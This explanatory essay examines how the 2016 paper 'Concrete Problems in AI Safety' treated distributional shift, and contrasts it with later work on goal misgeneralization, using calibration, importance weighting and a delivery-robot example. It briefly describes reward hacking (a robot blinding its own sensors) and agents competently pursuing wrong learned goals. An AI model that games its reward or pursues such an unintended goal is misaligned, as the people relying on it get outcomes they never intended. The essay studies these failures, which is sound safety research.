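# Distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and the later idea of goal misgeneralization

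## The 2016 paper and the two failures compared

Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which a machine-learning system is trained and those in which it is used. For example, a program trained to read X-rays from one hospital's scanner faces a shift when a second hospital uses it with a different scanner. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) named robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems. It warned that a system could perform badly in unfamiliar conditions while wrongly treating its performance as good. In 2021 and 2022, other researchers described a different failure under distributional shift, now called goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The two failures are easy to confuse because in both, a system that did well in training behaves badly in new conditions.

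### The paper and its five problems

Six people wrote the 2016 paper. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at the AI company OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), credits the Google Brain researchers with leading the work.

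Amodei and colleagues wanted to give machine-learning researchers something to test. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative. Much of the public debate concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen objectives. Amodei and colleagues thought that accidents could be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios, and that dwelling on them could make the discussion less precise. So they picked problems that were ready for experiments in 2016, reviewed the literature on each and proposed experiments. Olah called the problems minor issues at the time that would matter for future systems. OpenAI noted that many were old problems, which the paper examined in the context of the newest systems.

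"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for that task produces harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, but left those subjects out. Later writers on safety have kept the category of accidents. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, for example, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) separate accidents from misuse and from structural risks, where bad outcomes follow even though the system does, in the narrow sense, what its designers intended.

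To make the five problems concrete, Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that cleans up messes in an office.

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision, or covers the mess with something it cannot see through.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray cellphone, but its designers cannot have it ask the office workers about every object it finds.
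- Safe exploration: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, and none of its trials should involve a wet mop and an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: cleaning strategies that the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues sorted these problems by cause, and they put distributional shift in a group where the designers have specified the correct objective.

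### Training, reward and proxies

A machine-learning system gets its rules from data, in a process called training, rather than from a programmer who writes them out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that help determine its output, using examples. Deployment is the later stage, when someone puts the system into operational use. Conditions that the training data did not cover are off-distribution (most papers write "out-of-distribution"). The term comes from statistics, which treats the training examples as draws from a pool of possible situations. In deployment, the draws may come from a different pool.

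Much of the work on goal misgeneralization concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Murphy (2024) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. The learning system, called the agent, acts in an environment. After each action, the agent receives an observation from the environment and uses it to update its internal state. A rule called the policy, written π, then turns that state into the next action. A reward function R(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to each action *a* in each state *s*. Training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected value of the total reward R(*s*₀, *a*₀) + R(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … up to the end of the task.

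A reward can be very simple. In the mazes used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), an agent gets +1 for reaching an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other move. Reaching the cross in five moves earns 0.6 and reaching it in ten earns 0.1, so training favours short routes. But the agent receives only pictures of the maze and these numbers, with no indication of whether the colour, the shape, or both matter.

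The training objective is the reward or other score that training optimizes, which designers write or choose. The learned goal is the goal that best describes what the trained system's behaviour achieves, and it may differ from the training objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does not require the system to represent a learned goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

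Learned goals can differ from training objectives because of proxies, which correlate with the objective during training but may not later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give an example from evolution in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Evolution optimizes for genetic fitness, but it produced humans, who tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. For most of the species' history, pursuing food served fitness well enough.

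Brown and Young showed that an agent's behaviour can stay orderly outside its training distribution, rather than becoming erratic and aimless. They trained 108 agents in mazes that held one object each, some agents on a single goal and some on two goals in succession. Then they put every agent into mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They used part of the results to score each object for each agent, and used the scores to predict the rest. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. The training reward did not require this consistency. The mazes were simple, eight squares by eight, so the figure can't safely be applied to larger systems.

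### One delivery robot, two failures

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot on a housing estate. The robot earns +1 when a parcel reaches the address on its label, minus a small penalty for each minute the delivery takes. Every building on the estate has a single entrance, a front door facing the street, so every parcel in training goes to a front door. After thousands of deliveries, the robot rarely fails. The company then sends it to a converted factory with a courtyard, a ramp and several entrances, where a parcel is addressed to a workshop at the back.

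One version of the robot gets lost in the courtyard, which lacks the kerb and straight path it had always steered by on the estate. It circles for a while and ends up wedged against a bicycle rack. This is a capability failure, in which the system loses its competence outside the training distribution and gets stuck, breaks or acts at random.

Another version of the robot has no trouble with the building. It climbs the ramp, waits for a van to pass, steers round the bicycles and leaves the parcel at the front door, so the workshop never receives it. This is goal misgeneralization. The company trained the robot on a correct objective, and the robot stays competent off-distribution but pursues a different goal. It aims for the front door, which was a proxy for the address on the label.

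The company could not have found this out from the training record. "Take the parcel to the address on the label" and "take the parcel to the front door" lead to the same place in every delivery on the estate, so they earn the same reward. This is an example of underdetermination, in which several learned functions fit the training data equally well. Something other than the reward then determines which function training produces. Shah and colleagues point to the learning system's inductive biases, which are its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, and to chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

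If the company had instead rewarded the robot for reaching the front door, perhaps because a sensor there was cheap to install, the fault would be in the reward. The parcel would end up in the same wrong place, but the robot would be doing what the reward favoured. This is reward misspecification, in which the training objective does not capture what the designers want. In the case above, the reward was right, so a designer who checked it would find nothing to correct.

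The delivery robot is a made-up example, but experiments have produced similar failures. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed this partner through a field of obstacles and kept collecting penalties. By competently pursuing the wrong goal, it scored worse than it would have by doing nothing or moving at random, which would usually have earned it 0 or 1.

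The lost robot still has its parcel, whereas the robot with the wrong goal has left its parcel with whoever opens the front door. The remedies also differ. Better maps and steering would help the lost robot but would only get the other one to the wrong door sooner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the general point that measures that would normally improve a system's behaviour in new conditions may be ineffective or even harmful when the system has the wrong goal.

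The lost robot fits the 2016 description only in part. If it stops and calls for help, it has failed to deliver the parcel, but it has failed gracefully, which is the fallback OpenAI asked for in its announcement. Amodei and colleagues feared something closer to a robot that is lost and drives on at full speed. That robot lacks calibration, the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right.

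How to classify the failure of the robot at the front door depends on whose definitions one uses. Gabriel and colleagues list a lack of robustness to distributional shift under capability failures and goal misgeneralization under goal-related failures, which would put the 2016 problem and the later one in separate categories. Bengio and colleagues define an out-of-distribution failure more broadly, as any failure to perform the intended function on inputs, environments or tasks that training did not include, and both robots meet that definition. Both also cause accidents in the 2016 sense, since the company had one result in mind and got another.

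So the history is open to dispute, and three questions need answers. Did Amodei and colleagues anticipate the second failure in 2016, or do only their broadest terms happen to cover it? Why did they choose to describe the first failure, bad performance that the system mistakes for good? What did the researchers who described goal misgeneralization in 2021 and 2022 take from the earlier paper?

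## Distributional shift as the 2016 paper described it

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses distributional shift in its seventh section, which begins by noting that people will make some mistakes when they fly an aeroplane, visit a country with a very different culture or look after children for the first time. But Amodei and colleagues wrote that a key and often rare skill in such situations is to recognize one's own ignorance instead of assuming that habits from other situations will carry over. They wrote that machine-learning systems have the same problem.

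### The set-up and the target

Amodei and colleagues called the training distribution p₀ and the deployment distribution p*. Each assigns a probability to every situation the model might encounter. For simplicity, they considered a single change from p₀ to p*, although conditions can also drift gradually while a system keeps learning.

Designers usually have many labelled examples from p₀, meaning examples paired with the right answer, and few or none from p*. A speech recognizer in daily use takes in plenty of audio, but nobody transcribes it by hand. The designers therefore can't count the recognizer's errors to decide whether to retrain or withdraw it. They have to judge whether it still works from the audio and its output.

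Under these conditions, Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that "performs reasonably" on p*. They meant that it often performs well and knows when it is performing badly, so that it can ideally act conservatively or ask a person for help. A confidence score that drops when errors become more common would be enough to count as knowing in this sense.

The word "often" allows for some failures, and a model can fail at its task while correctly reporting the failure. A speech recognizer that gets half the words wrong on a noisy street, but marks those words as doubtful, meets the requirement to know when it is performing badly. Amodei and colleagues worried most about a model that meets neither requirement because it does badly off-distribution and still rates its performance as good.

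### Silent failures and calibration

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses speech recognition as its first example of distributional shift. A recognizer trained on clean speech does very poorly on noisy speech, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers. Some of the paper's coauthors had seen this in their own work.

In a medical example from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. Suppose a hospital sends every diagnosis below 90 per cent confidence to a doctor. The doctor may correct a wrong diagnosis made at 55 per cent confidence, but one made at 98 per cent goes straight to the patient. Similarly, a language model might produce offensive text while confidently rating it as harmless.

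Amodei and colleagues expected worse failures from agents that act in the world. An agent in charge of a power grid might wrongly but confidently perceive that a region is short of power, conclude that it urgently needs more and that an overload is unlikely, and so overload the grid. The cleaning robot, having found harsh cleaning materials useful on factory floors, could do a lot of harm with them in an office. If the office has pets, which the robot has never seen before, it might try to wash them with soap. More generally, they explained, an agent whose perception or rules of thumb come from the wrong distribution may badly misunderstand its situation and do harm without recognizing it as harm.

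Dario Amodei gave a real example of distributional shift that summer, in an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*. A Google photo application had labelled people of colour as gorillas, which Amodei attributed partly to training photographs that mostly showed white people. He thought the application should have detected that the picture was unlike its training data and been careful about which label to assign.

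These are silent failures, in which a system performs badly but its output gives no sign of it. Safety checks can fail silently too. For example, a delivery robot might cross a road only if its vision system rates the way as clear. If that vision system was trained in conditions unlike those it now faces, it may rate the way as clear when it isn't, and the robot will cross when the check should have stopped it.

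Designers need a well-calibrated system to make such failures visible. In such a system, predictions made with 80 per cent confidence should be correct about 80 per cent of the time (Huo, Zhang and Tang, *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, 2025). Suppose a speech recognizer assigns 90 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 words. On clean speech it gets 900 of them right, so it is well calibrated. On a noisy street it gets only 500 right but still assigns 90 per cent confidence. If its confidence fell to 50 per cent, it would be no more accurate, but its users would know to check the transcript.

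Researchers often summarize such gaps with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. In the example, the error is 0 for clean speech and 0.4 for the street.

A low calibration error does not guarantee that a system can detect when it is performing badly, because its confidence also has to differ between cases. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a perfectly calibrated model can be uninformative. If 1 per cent of patients have a disease, a classifier that reports a 1 per cent chance for every patient has no calibration error, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to examine.

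Calibration on p₀ is poor evidence of calibration on p*, so designers cannot rely on calibrating a model before they release it. Ovadia and colleagues, who cited the 2016 paper on the need for robustness, tested this on image classifiers. They used temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. Then they distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The corrected models were well calibrated on undistorted images, but their calibration error grew significantly as the distortion increased. The researchers also gave images without digits to models trained on handwritten digits, and most methods still produced high confidence.

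### Importance weighting

Software engineers write contracts that state what a component guarantees. By analogy, Amodei and colleagues said that most machine-learning systems have an extremely brittle implicit contract, which requires a system to work well only if the training distribution p₀ and the test distribution p* are identical. This condition is hard to check and rarely holds. Several of the paper's remedies replace it with a weaker condition.

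One weaker condition is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its right answer stays the same. In symbols, p₀(*x*) and p*(*x*) differ, while p₀(*y*|*x*) = p*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is the input and *y* the right answer. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in age or background, but where the same symptoms indicate the same disease.

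If covariate shift holds, designers can estimate a model's error in deployment from labelled examples of the training distribution. They multiply the error on each example by the weight p*(*x*)/p₀(*x*), so that situations more common in deployment than in training count for more. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out why this works. For a list of separate situations, their derivation comes down to one line:

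Σ p₀(*x*) · [p*(*x*)/p₀(*x*)] · error(*x*) = Σ p*(*x*) · error(*x*)

The left-hand side is an average over training conditions, which the designers can measure. The p₀(*x*) cancels, leaving the average error in deployment.

A hypothetical cleaning robot is trained on 90 per cent office jobs and 10 per cent factory jobs, but will be deployed on an equal mix of the two. It makes a mistake in 2 per cent of office jobs and 30 per cent of factory jobs. Its designers have 1,000 labelled test jobs, in the same proportions as the training jobs.

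| | Offices | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training | 90% | 10% |
| Share of deployment | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Mistakes in the 1,000 test jobs | 18 | 30 |
| Mistakes after weighting | 10 | 150 |

Without weights, the designers count 48 mistakes in 1,000 jobs and expect an error rate of 4.8 per cent. With weights, they count 160 and expect 16 per cent. The second figure is correct, since half of 2 per cent plus half of 30 per cent is 16 per cent. The designers need no labels from deployment, only the proportions of offices and factories there.

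The weights can also guide retraining. One factory mistake now counts as much as nine office mistakes, so training should emphasise factories more. But in deep neural networks, the weights often have little lasting effect. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights changed standard networks early in training, but that the effect faded as training continued. For most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, the final result was indistinguishable from training without weights. A smaller set of experiments, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), came to broadly the same conclusion. The effect probably fades because a large network can end up fitting nearly all its training examples, which leaves little error for the weights to act on. This fading does not affect the weighted estimate of 16 per cent,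 provided that the test jobs were not used in training.

Amodei and colleagues named a different weakness, which is that the estimate's variance is very large, or even infinite, unless p₀ and p* are close together. Suppose factories had made up 1 per cent of training instead of 10. Each factory job would have a weight of 50, so one more mistake on a factory job among the 1,000 test jobs would raise the estimate by five percentage points. If only one of the 1,000 were a factory job, its weight would be 500. The estimate would then be about 1 per cent if the robot did that job well and about 51 per cent if it did not, while the true figure is 16 per cent. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) makes the same point about retraining, where one example with a huge weight can dominate the resulting model.

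Statisticians can make the estimate steadier by shrinking the weights toward 1, but this biases it. Kimura and Hino describe a version that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in the table become about 0.75 and 2.24, and the estimate falls to about 8 per cent, half the true figure.

If the training data contain no factories, the formula for the factory weight divides by zero, and there are no factory jobs to weight. The designers can still compute a weighted estimate from the offices alone, but it will be too low. Offices have a weight of 0.5/1, so an office error rate of 2 per cent becomes an estimate of 1 per cent, while the true rate is still 16 per cent. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proved that this holds for every classifier. Whenever deployment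 includes situations that training could never have produced, the weighted estimate is lower than the true error.

Fang and colleagues also proposed a fix, which treats the new situations separately and trains directly on labelled examples from them. In a small demonstration, a classifier had to separate red points from blue ones in four squares, but its main training data came from only two. Ordinary importance weighting did well in one version of the task and failed completely in another. The fixed method did well in both, using one labelled point from each square. Designers in the 2016 set-up, however, may not have even that many labelled examples from the new situations.

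The covariate shift assumption also can't be tested without labels from deployment. For example, the robot's new office might keep documents awaiting signature in trays on the floor, where they look just like the waste paper that the robot was right to throw away in training. The right answer for the same input has changed, but the robot's camera records nothing unusual. Amodei and colleagues considered this particularly troubling for safety, because a remedy that relies on an untestable assumption can itself fail silently.

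### Models that fit both distributions

Weights are unnecessary if the same model predicts best under both p₀ and p*. This happens when the model family, the set of candidate models, is well-specified, meaning that it includes the true relation between inputs and answers. If that relation is a straight line and the designers fit straight lines, data from any stretch of it will lead them to the same line, apart from errors due to limited data. But a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve may be badly wrong on the next.

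Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that models are often mis-specified in practice. More flexible model families, such as large neural networks, reduce this problem but do not remove it. Even the set of all Turing machines, which covers every possible computer program, can be mis-specified in effect, because a finite amount of data can only pick out programs up to a certain length, and describing nature may require a longer one.

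"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also asked whether bootstrapping, which means training several networks on resampled versions of the data and seeing how much they differ, could reveal how uncertain a network is on data unlike its training data. Ovadia and colleagues later tested a similar method, ensembles of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In the image tests, these ensembles were better calibrated than the other methods under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Their calibration still got worse as the shift increased.

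Designers can drop the covariate shift assumption by modelling how the inputs arise. They might assume, for example, that a disease becomes more common but presents the same way as before in patients who have it, so that p(*y*) changes while p(*x*|*y*) stays fixed. Such assumptions are usually easier to test, because they have consequences for the inputs as well as for the missing labels. But Amodei and colleagues cited a large body of experiments in which such generative models performed very poorly when they were mis-specified. Generative models are even more fragile under mis-specification than models that only predict *y* from *x*.

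A more modest approach is to specify only part of the model. The paper's example is a linear regression, *y* = ⟨*w**, *x*⟩ + *v*. Here *w** is a list of fixed coefficients, ⟨*w**, *x*⟩ is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, and *v* is noise. The designers assume nothing about the noise except that it averages zero for every input, E[*v*|*x*] = 0. That is enough to identify *w**, and the same *w** minimizes the squared prediction error even if the distribution of *x* changes. The example still assumes a linear relation, so it relaxes only one part of the usual specification.

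Economists had developed many tools of this kind, including instrumental variables and the generalized method of moments, which estimates unknown quantities from equations between averages. Machine learning researchers had used them less. Amodei and colleagues found the approach promising, but left open whether it could handle complex modern applications or would only yield simple models and cautious predictions.

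### Estimating errors without labels

One partially specified method, unsupervised risk estimation, directly addresses the need to know when a model is performing badly. Designers take a finished model and unlabelled data from p* and estimate how often the model is wrong, without having to improve it. Amodei and colleagues saw this as a way to handle very large shifts. Even if p* looks nothing like p₀ and accurate predictions are hopeless, the method only has to return a high error estimate.

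Jacob Steinhardt, one of the six who wrote the 2016 paper, also co-wrote a paper that month on how to count errors without knowing the right answers, *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016). The method splits each input into three parts that give independent evidence about the answer. Predictions from the three parts are probably right if they agree, but some of them must be wrong if they disagree.

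In a simplified case, the parts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². At 90 per cent accuracy they agree 82 per cent of the time, and at 60 per cent accuracy they agree 52 per cent of the time. The designers can therefore calculate the accuracy from the rate of agreement they observe. If the parts differ in accuracy, the designers can calculate the accuracies of three parts from the rates of agreement between each pair.

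But an agreement rate of 82 per cent also fits an accuracy of 10 per cent, since 0.1² + 0.9² gives the same result. Steinhardt and Liang illustrate the corresponding limit of their method with a model that learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. If the meanings of 0 and 1 are swapped in deployment, the images look the same as before, but the model is wrong whenever it used to be right. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal the swap. Steinhardt and Liang resolve the ambiguity by reporting the lowest error that fits the data, which is correct only if the model's answers still match the true labels better than any relabelling of those answers would.

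The independence assumption can fail as well. If a passing lorry corrupts all three parts of a recording in the same way, they may all indicate the same wrong word, and the estimated error will be too low. Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge that some assumption about p* is unavoidable, but argue that theirs is surprisingly weak and that reweighting allows only for small shifts.

### Wider training and cautious action

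Designers can also train a model on several distributions at once, in the hope that if it works on all of them, it will work on a new one. One of the 2016 authors had found that this worked in speech recognition. Amodei and colleagues still wanted designers to stress-test such a model on conditions substantially different from those it was trained on, and thought it would probably need a way to detect inputs too novel for good predictions.

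This caution has held up in later speech systems. Huo and colleagues note that training on varied data has made modern recognizers more accurate in noise, but that such training does not explicitly address whether a recognizer's confidence is reliable.

A system that detects it is off-distribution could ask a person for help, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identifies two difficulties with this. When the output is complex, such as the full grammatical structure of a sentence, it may be unclear what to ask. In an emergency, there may be no time to wait for the answer.

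The alternative is to act conservatively. In reachability analysis, designers let a system pursue its task only while a known cautious policy could still bring it back to a safe region. For instance, a delivery drone might be free to choose its route as long as it always has enough battery left to reach a landing site. As far as Amodei and colleagues knew, nobody had yet combined such methods with ways of detecting off-distribution failures. Without detection, a system has no signal for when to switch to the cautious policy.

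Agents can gather information as well as stop or ask. An agent that cannot make out what someone is saying could move closer. It could try a potentially dangerous chemical reaction under controlled conditions first, or practise on accented speech before it has to rely on understanding it. People do this routinely, but reinforcement-learning systems in 2016 did little of it, perhaps because their usual training environments were too simple to require it.

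### The proposed speech experiment

Amodei and colleagues returned to speech for their first proposed demonstration. Researchers would train a state-of-the-art recognizer on a standard dataset (they cited a collection of speech based on the *Wall Street Journal*) and test it on other kinds of recording, such as noisy and accented speech. The recognizer's confidence would have to match its accuracy, even if it transcribed these recordings poorly, and it could not lose performance on the original data. A further experiment would require a reinforcement-learning agent to interpret speech as part of a larger task, and would study how the agent should respond to its own estimates of its transcription errors.

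Huo and colleagues ran something close to the first experiment on Whisper, a speech recognizer from OpenAI. They added noise to recordings in steps, from well below the level of the speech to far above it. Whisper's word errors began to climb rapidly once the noise was louder than the speech, but its calibration deteriorated sharply only when the noise had roughly three to ten times the power of the speech. Between those levels, Whisper made more errors and its confidence fell to match, which is much like the behaviour "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for. In severe noise, however, 10 to 20 per cent of its output tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong and had a confidence above 0.7.

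They then trained a small additional model to spot tokens that were probably overconfident and lower their scores. In severe noise, this correction cut the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036, but it did much less to separate right tokens from wrong ones. With the confidence threshold set so that wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally common, 28.8 per cent of tokens were wrongly accepted or rejected before the correction and 27.8 per cent after it. They had also trained the additional model on artificial noise of the same kind and loudness as the noise in the test. The 2016 challenge was harder because it required calibration in conditions that the training data did not cover.

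Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues came nearer to that condition in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025). They retrained Whisper to give a confidence score for each word and compared it with an established method on eight speech datasets from outside its training domain. Even the smallest version did better than the established method on all eight.

Amodei and colleagues hoped eventually for a single method that would let models estimate their own performance on new distributions across many tasks, including vision and text analysis. Language models now handle a very wide range of tasks, but their confidence is still unreliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found current models overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a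 method that improves calibration by training a language model on mathematics problems to report its confidence before and after it reasons. Some of the benefit carried over to science and trivia questions, though gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

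## Why the paper described the failure as mistaken belief

Better calibration helps a system that has misjudged how well it is doing, so it suits distributional shift if the shift causes harm through false beliefs. Amodei and colleagues had taken that view well before their section on distributional shift, because near the start of the paper they sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong.

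### Three causes of accidents

Some accidents happen because the designers chose the wrong training objective (the 2016 paper's "objective function"). This causes harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, and more practice won't change that. Negative side effects and reward hacking both have this cause.

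In other cases the designers know the correct objective, or can at least consult someone who does, but frequent checks are impractical. The system has to extrapolate from a small number of judgements, and it may do so badly. This causes the scalable oversight problem. In the interview Conn published, Dario Amodei gave the example of a system that is supposed to keep a person happy but can't ask about every action. It may need a more easily measured proxy to predict whether the person is happy, and the proxy can be wrong.

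In the remaining accidents, the designers specified the correct objective, which would produce the right behaviour "were the system to have perfect beliefs". The system fails because it bases its decisions on too little or badly chosen data, or because its model is not expressive enough. Amodei and colleagues put safe exploration and distributional shift in this category.

The paper's abstract lists both safe exploration and distributional shift as undesirable behaviour during the learning process. This is slightly odd, because safe exploration concerns a system that is still learning, while distributional shift often causes trouble after training has ended. In the interview, Amodei compared the system to a child who has never touched a stove. The child may be learning about the world in the right way and still burn someone, because the child does not yet know what the button does. In this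 comparison, a system fails in new conditions because it has more to learn about the world, not because its goal is wrong.

### The unstated premise

Amodei and colleagues did not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it:

1. What a system does depends on the objective it acts on and on its beliefs about its situation.
2. The objective it acts on is the one its designers specified.
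3. The designers specified the correct objective.
4. So if the system behaves badly, its beliefs are at fault.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A robot with the right objective and an accurate map may still drop a parcel, but this can count as a mistaken belief if "belief" is broad enough to include knowing how to grip a parcel. The more important premise is that the system acts on its designers' objective. The 2016 paper never states this premise, and without it, a correct objective and perfect beliefs do not guarantee good behaviour.

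If the delivery robot's goal is to reach the front door, it will leave the parcel there even if it knows everything about the converted factory, including where the workshop is and that the company wants the parcel taken there. Shah and colleagues reject the paper's premise when they write that a system may pursue an undesired goal even when the specification is correct.

Amodei came close to stating the premise in the interview. He described the objective function as something that "really defines the goal of the system", or else as a way of judging whether the system does what its designers want. These are different roles. One of his examples was the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong. Calculating it requires a correct transcript, which the designers have during training but the recognizer doesn't have when it is in use. The score shapes the recognizer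 only during training, so it remains an open question whether the trained system aims at the same thing in new conditions, a question that doesn't arise if the objective function simply defines the system's goal.

A little later, Amodei called machine-learning systems literal-minded: "If you tell them to do X, they'll do exactly X." He was explaining side effects, and the remark fits the robot that moves the box, as it was rewarded for doing, and ignores the vase. The robot at the front door is a different case, because the company rewarded it for doing X and it learned to do Y, which had always coincided with X on the housing estate.

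The premise is true for some systems. A traditional chess program searches through possible moves and rates the resulting positions with a formula that its programmers wrote. It applies this formula at every move, even in unfamiliar positions. But many agents trained by reinforcement learning use the reward only during training, to adjust the policy's weights. In deployment, the policy turns states into actions without using the reward.

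### The essays behind the paper

Amodei and colleagues credited informal writings by two of the six authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, with inspiring parts of the paper. In a 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt had stated the premise that an AI system learns its model of reality flexibly from data, while its goal is "hard-coded in almost all situations". He mentioned one exception, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from someone's behaviour.

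Steinhardt thought this difference between knowledge and values had a more fundamental cause than the methods then in use. A system that learns false facts will make wrong predictions, which it could notice, but it might never receive evidence that it had learned the wrong values. At the factory, for example, the delivery robot finds a front door as it expects, and the handover goes as predicted. It therefore has no more reason to suspect an error there than it had on the estate.

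So Steinhardt had thought about wrong learned values, but he had not connected them with distributional shift, as the idea of goal misgeneralization later did. His essay discussed values under the heading "Extraordinary Engineering", in connection with highly capable future systems and global catastrophes. It discussed shift under "Ordinary Engineering", as one reason current models were fragile. His example was a program that labels names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92 per cent on one dataset to 58 per cent on another that looked much like it.

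Christiano's essays, which he described in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI, do not share a single view of the matter. *Problem*, an essay about safe AI from reinforcement learning, assumed that the learner maximizes its performance in each episode, or separate run of the task. Christiano called this assumption apparently optimistic, but his concern was whether the learner would treat episodes independently. He did not ask whether it might learn to pursue something other than the reward.

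Another of Christiano's essays, *Learning with catastrophes* (May 2016), avoids the issue. In it he considered failures so bad that even one would be too many. He imagined a judge who can look at a record of what an agent observed and did, and say whether it was catastrophic. Before each real episode, the designers would run the agent in every possible environment. If they found a catastrophe, they would add the record to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. This would take far too long, so Christiano suggested training an adversary to look for environments in which the agent fails.

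This method doesn't depend on why the agent misbehaved. It would penalize a wrong goal as readily as a false belief if the adversary found a situation in which the goal led to catastrophe. The closest thing to it in the 2016 paper's section on distributional shift is the advice to stress-test models on unfamiliar distributions.

### Places where a wrong goal might have fitted

One could object that the categories in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could already include wrong learned goals, among the accidents that happen when the correct objective is impractical to evaluate often. Those accidents also involve a system extrapolating badly from limited samples. In the interview, Amodei attributed such a system's errors to its never having properly seen the correct objective, which would be a fair description of the robot at the front door.

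But the company scored every delivery correctly. The 2016 paper's work on scalable oversight deals with training a system when its designers can judge only a small share of what it does, for example when it receives its reward in only a random 10 per cent of episodes. More scores from the same housing estate would not have separated "the address on the label" from "the front door", though a few deliveries to back doors might have. The robot's training lacked variety, so the problem was again distributional shift.

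In a footnote to the section on oversight, Amodei and colleagues came closer to questioning the premise. The footnote concerns hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent assigns tasks to sub-agents and rewards them for completing the tasks. They noted that the sub-agents may act in ways that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as people may worry that the top-level agent does not serve theirs. They found the analogy intriguing but did not develop it. The sub-agents optimize an artificial reward set by the top-level agent, so the obvious explanation for a conflict is that the top-level agent misspecified the reward.

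### What the authors said about their choices

Amodei explained the sorting in the interview, but not why he and his coauthors took the premise for granted. Their statements about how they came to write the paper and what they wanted from it suggest some reasons.

Amodei traced his interest in safety to his work at Baidu and Google, where he had noticed how brittle an accurate speech recognizer could be. He had become particularly interested in reinforcement learning only in the previous year. A speech recognizer outputs words rather than pursuing a goal such as delivering a parcel, so its failures are naturally described as mistaking one word for another. Someone who first encountered distributional shift in speech recognition would therefore have seen it as a problem of mistaken belief. Amodei did not make this connection himself, but his account of how he came to the subject makes it plausible.

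Existing research also pointed toward this description. Amodei and colleagues wrote that distributional shift and safe exploration already had a sizable literature, so they spent much of their space reviewing it. They found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, so they tried to define those problems more clearly. The literature relevant to shift included work on detecting anomalies, testing hypotheses and transferring what a model has learned from one task to another. They thought a full review would need its own paper.

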